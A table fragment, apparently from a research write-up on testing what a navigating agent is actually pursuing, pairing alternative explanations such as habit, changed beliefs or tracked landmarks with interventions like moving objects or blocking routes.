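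| The analyst's labels | The analyst has divided a gradual change into two categories | Fix the categories on some episodes and test them on others. They should predict choices better than a single continuous measure, such as the difference in distance. |
| An object the agent tracks but doesn't seek | The network registers B as a landmark or a danger | Move B, or edit its registered location. The agent should go to the new place. |
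| Changed beliefs | The agent seeks the same thing throughout but registers it in a different place, or registers the route as blocked | Decode the object's location and the route in both kinds of episode. They should be correct in both, and correcting any errors should not change the target. |
| A habit | The agent follows moves or route signals that worked in training | Block the usual route or move the destination. The agent should still find its way there. |
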